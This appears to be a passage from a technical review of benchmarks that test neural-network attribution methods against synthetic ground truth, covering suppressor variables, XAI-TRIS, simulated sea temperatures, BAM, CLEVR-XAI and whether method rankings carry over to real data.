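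The objection is weak for a network that is correct on every string, so independent filling seems the better choice there for finding out what the network used. For a network trained on photographs, both options have a real drawback.

The choice also affects how to read experiments on correlation. Liu and colleagues generated Gaussian features with adjustable correlation and scored methods by faithfulness, which they define as the correlation between the features' weights and the changes in output when each feature is removed. On linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. Scores fell as feature correlation rose, and LIME's dropped by up to about 90% when it reached 0.99.

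Part of that fall comes from the measure. It fills in the removed feature from the data, and at a correlation of 0.99 the other features almost determine that feature. In a linear model, the output then changes by the feature's weight times the small part of its value that the other features don't predict. A method that assumes independence gives the weight times the feature's full distance from its mean, so it can score badly even when it is exactly right by its own definition.

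### Inputs that help without being related to the label

An input can be useful to a model even if it has no relation to the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It carries information about the noise in another input, which the model uses to remove that noise.

Let the label y be a coin toss, and let d be a disturbance, independent of y, that is 1 a quarter of the time. The first input is x₁ = y XOR d, a copy of the label that the disturbance sometimes flips, and the second is x₂ = d. The first input predicts the label with 75% accuracy by itself, while the second is no better than guessing. Together they determine the label exactly, since x₁ XOR x₂ = y.

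Whether an attribution method should give credit to x₂ depends on the standard used. A network that computes x₁ XOR x₂ depends on both bits equally, so both matter by every standard based on the network's behaviour. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) instead count an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the label or the designers built one in, so they treat credit to a pure suppressor as an error.

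Their reason is that people often expect a map to show features truly related to the outcome. A doctor who sees x₂ highlighted may conclude that it is a sign of the disease. This is a fair warning about how people read maps, but it does not make the map wrong about the network. If the sensor that supplies x₂ broke, the network would become less accurate, and a map that left out x₂ would not show this risk.

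*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. The paper uses the second, as it says most evaluation frameworks do.

The association standard also has trouble with plain XOR. If d were a fair coin toss, x₁ would no longer be associated with the label either, so neither input would count as important. Clark and colleagues avoid this result only because their standard also accepts associations that hold by construction.

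### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

The XAI-TRIS images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain one or both of two tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, in the form of a T and an L. The pixels of the shapes are the ground truth. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions but multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it.
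- In the third task, the shapes can appear anywhere and in four orientations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors, because background pixels next to the shape are now correlated with the noise that covers it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination and tested 16 attribution methods on up to three architectures: logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network.

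In most cases the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Weaker classifiers do not seem to be the cause, since accuracy was at least as high on the smoothed background in eight of the nine combinations of task and architecture. Clark and colleagues attribute the worse maps to suppressors. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish background pixels marked in error from those marked because the network uses them.

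In their tests on smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which is an edge detector that uses the image but not the network, outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on the moving shapes and on XOR. Smoothed noise has few sharp edges, so most of the edges in such an image belong to the shapes. A method can therefore score well in this setting without any information about the classifier.

### Tables of continuous features

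In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) use a test closer to the Boolean ones. Their version of XOR has ten independent features drawn from a normal distribution, and the label is more likely to be 1 when the product x₁x₂ is large. Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label by itself. They trained a network with three hidden layers and recorded the median rank each method gave x₁ and x₂ on 10,000 samples. DeepLIFT, SHAP and their own method, L2X, did best.

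KernelSHAP, the form of SHAP they used, had performed at about chance on Boolean XOR with 12 inputs. Both experiments used the software's default setting for the number of samples, so the difference in performance probably comes more from that setting than from the move to continuous features.

L2X trains a second network to select a fixed number of features that carry as much information as possible about the model's output. One weakness, shown in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), is that the selection itself can encode the prediction, much as relevance maps did in the ANDOR experiments. The paper also tested L2X on synthetic data in which one feature controls which others matter. L2X selected this control feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, but found about 80% of the true features overall.

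More recently, *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used synthetic tabular data with 20 features and three classes, where only the first five or six features affect the label. The rules that determine the label are linear, nonlinear with few features, or based on products of features. Katakam's method takes the gradient, keeps only the directions in which gradients are consistently large across the training data, and multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its mean. The table shows the average rank correlation with the ground truth and, in brackets, the share of attribution that falls on features unrelated to the label.

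| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 (7%) | 0.516 (24%) | 0.534 (40%) |
| SHAP | 0.642 (16%) | 0.511 (41%) | 0.466 (50%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 (25%) | 0.403 (45%) | 0.432 (53%) |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 (30%) | 0.400 (46%) | 0.431 (54%) |
| LIME | 0.696 (17%) | 0.358 (62%) | 0.230 (63%) |

LIME's linear fit does well on the linear rule and poorly on the others. AGOP-IxG scores highest on every task, but the ground truth for the nonlinear rules is also a gradient times an input, calculated from the true function. This gives methods of that form an advantage over SHAP and LIME, though not a decisive one, because plain input times gradient scores much lower than SHAP.

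The figures in brackets are hard to interpret because the labels contain random noise, which the networks memorised in reaching 100% accuracy on the training data. They may well have used the unrelated features to do so. Some of the attribution to those features could therefore be correct, and a method that filters it out would score higher for describing the rule instead of the network.

### Simulated sea temperatures

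In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, using the correlations between points in real monthly observations. They designed the target function as a sum of 458 terms, one for each point. Each term is a piecewise linear function of the temperature at its point and is 0 when that temperature is at its average. The ground truth for a point is its term in the sum.

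The network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance on 100,000 test maps. Integrated gradients, input times gradient, occlusion and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the ground truth. The correlations were close to zero for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

The gradient's failure follows from its definition. If a term is 2x, where x is the temperature's deviation from average, and the temperature is one unit below average, the gradient is +2 but the contribution is −2. Temperatures are below average about as often as above it, so the agreements and disagreements in sign cancel out. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore describe the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, which is useful but different from attribution.

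For a sum of separate terms with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and occlusion return each term exactly, so they would score 1 on the true function. Nearly all of the shortfall in the 0.8 score must therefore come from the difference between that function and the network, even though the network predicts almost perfectly. Correlation is a likely reason for the difference. If two neighbouring points nearly always have similar temperatures, a network can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its predictions but a large effect on the correct map. On a Boolean function, the tester can rule out such a difference by checking the network against the whole truth table.

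### Pasted dogs and rendered shapes

Boxes drawn around objects may not mark the correct explanation, because the classifier may rely on the background. Designed images avoid this problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that many ImageNet classes often appear only with specific backgrounds.

To control the background, Yang and Kim built BAM, a benchmark that pastes objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, with 1,000 images for every combination. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. They concluded that the object matters more to the first network than to the second. This claim concerns only relative importance, so it doesn't require specifying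 how much attribution each pixel should receive.

BAM has three scores. The first compares the attribution on the object between the two networks. The second counts how often the scene network's map gives a pasted object less relevance than the piece of scene it covers. The third adds a patch that looks like a dog but leaves the network's output almost unchanged, and checks whether the map changes. Among the methods that produce maps, GradCAM had the highest contrast between the two networks. GradCAM and the plain gradient also gave the fewest false positives on the other two scores. Most of the other methods greatly increased the relevance of the patched area in over 80% of images.

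*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple solids on a grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the sphere's pixels are the ground truth. The ground truth changes with the question even when the picture stays the same, so an edge detector, which uses only the picture, could not identify which object to mark. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about one object, 98.2% of which the network answers correctly, and 100,000 complex questions that involve comparisons or relations.

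The next table shows the average share of relevance inside the target object. The complex questions here exclude those that require counting.

| Method | Simple questions | Simple questions, large objects | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
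| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

(Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.)

The methods rank in almost the same order for simple and complex questions, which is encouraging. The order is less stable across object sizes, and on large objects the plain gradient ranks above integrated gradients.

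### Do the rankings carry over?

| Benchmark | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, XOR | DeepLIFT, SHAP, L2X | |
| Clark and colleagues | an edge detector, in some settings | most methods on correlated backgrounds |
| Katakam | AGOP-IxG, then mostly SHAP | LIME on nonlinear rules |
| Mamalakis and colleagues | integrated gradients, input times gradient, occlusion, basic relevance propagation | plain gradient, SmoothGrad |
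| Yang and Kim | GradCAM, plain gradient | guided backpropagation |
| CLEVR-XAI | relevance propagation, integrated gradients | GradCAM |

No method is best on every benchmark, and some rankings reverse between benchmarks. GradCAM is among the best methods on BAM and the worst in the CLEVR-XAI table. The plain gradient does well on BAM, but its attributions have almost no correlation with the correct ones on sea temperatures. Input times gradient is among the best on sea temperatures but near the bottom on rendered shapes.

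Differences in object size and scoring probably explain some of the reversals. GradCAM enlarges a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, so its relevance spills over the edges of small objects. BAM's objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, and its scores compare averages over the object, which a coarse map can get right. CLEVR-XAI requires the relevance to fall inside the object, and the share of GradCAM's relevance that does so triples when the object is large. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* includes very small shapes in its synthetic images to expose this weakness.

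Even the ranking of layer-wise relevance propagation's variants reverses between the tests on sea temperatures and rendered shapes. On sea temperatures, the basic rule works well, while a rule that passes on only positive contributions mixes up evidence for and against the prediction. On rendered shapes, the positive-only rule is the best of all, and a close relative of the basic rule performs very poorly when applied to every layer. The sea temperature test scores the sign of each contribution, whereas the shapes test removes the signs and scores only the location.

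The more direct question is whether the ranking of methods on designed data predicts their ranking on real data. Katakam ran the same five methods on two real datasets, Adult (income) and Credit (credit card default), using remove-and-retrain. AGOP-IxG, which had come first on the synthetic tasks, came last on Adult and third on Credit. LIME, which had come last on two synthetic tasks, came first on Credit. Katakam does not correlate the synthetic and real rankings, but readers can do so from the published averages.

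| Synthetic task | Rank correlation with Adult | Rank correlation with Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sparse nonlinear | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Interaction | −0.6 | −0.1 |

These figures give no sign of transfer, but they are weak evidence against it. With only five methods, a random order reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The methods are also nearly tied on the real data, where their scores differ by less than 0.01 on each dataset. Katakam points out that remove-and-retrain measures an average ranking of the features over the whole dataset, while the synthetic tests score each decision separately. The correlation between the two real datasets' rankings of the methods is also negative, at −0.5.

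Rankings of attribution methods seem to be unstable in general, not just between synthetic and real data. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that they can diverge widely when the architecture, dataset or evaluation protocol changes, and that they were consistent only between checkpoints of the same training run. A synthetic benchmark that fails to predict the ranking on a real dataset may therefore be no worse a predictor than another real dataset.

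Liu and colleagues try to narrow the gap between synthetic and real data by building synthetic copies of real datasets. For a dataset of wines with 11 measured properties, they generated artificial wines with the same correlations and gave each a quality score based on the most similar real wines. Models trained on the real and artificial wines received similar explanations on a shared set of real ones, which suggests that the copy was a reasonable substitute. The ranking of attribution methods depended on the metric. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for dependent features, had a correlation of 0.945 with the exact Shapley values, the highest of any method, but under remove-and-retrain it scored 0.549, below the 0.698 for random weights. Liu and colleagues write that a gap almost certainly remains.

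### What a failure shows, and what a success shows

Yang and Kim give the usual argument for simple tests. A method that does well on BAM may still fail on natural photographs, but a method that fails an easier test is likely to fail more difficult ones too. The argument works if the simple test is easier in every respect that matters to the method. That isn't always the case, because a picture with a tiny target is hard for GradCAM even though a person finds it simple.

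Knowing the cause of a failure lets one look for the same cause elsewhere. On input D, integrated gradients missed the decisive zeros because it multiplies by the distance from the baseline. The same multiplication causes trouble in the rendered scenes, where the grey background is far from a black baseline and can therefore receive relevance although it contains no information. Integrated gradients placed only 27% of its relevance on the target object with a black baseline, but 71% with the average colour as the baseline. Understanding the failure on eight bits would have given reason to distrust the black baseline.

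A high score is stronger evidence that an attribution method works when a bad method would struggle to match it. The edge detector's results show that high scores on smoothed backgrounds are weak evidence. A high score on questions about one object among ten is more convincing, because it is harder to get by luck or by copying the picture.

Success on a test also shows only that a method can handle the difficulties in that test. Occlusion was among the best methods on 458 correlated sea temperatures, where the function is a sum and no input can substitute for another. But it marked nothing on input C, where inputs can substitute for one another.
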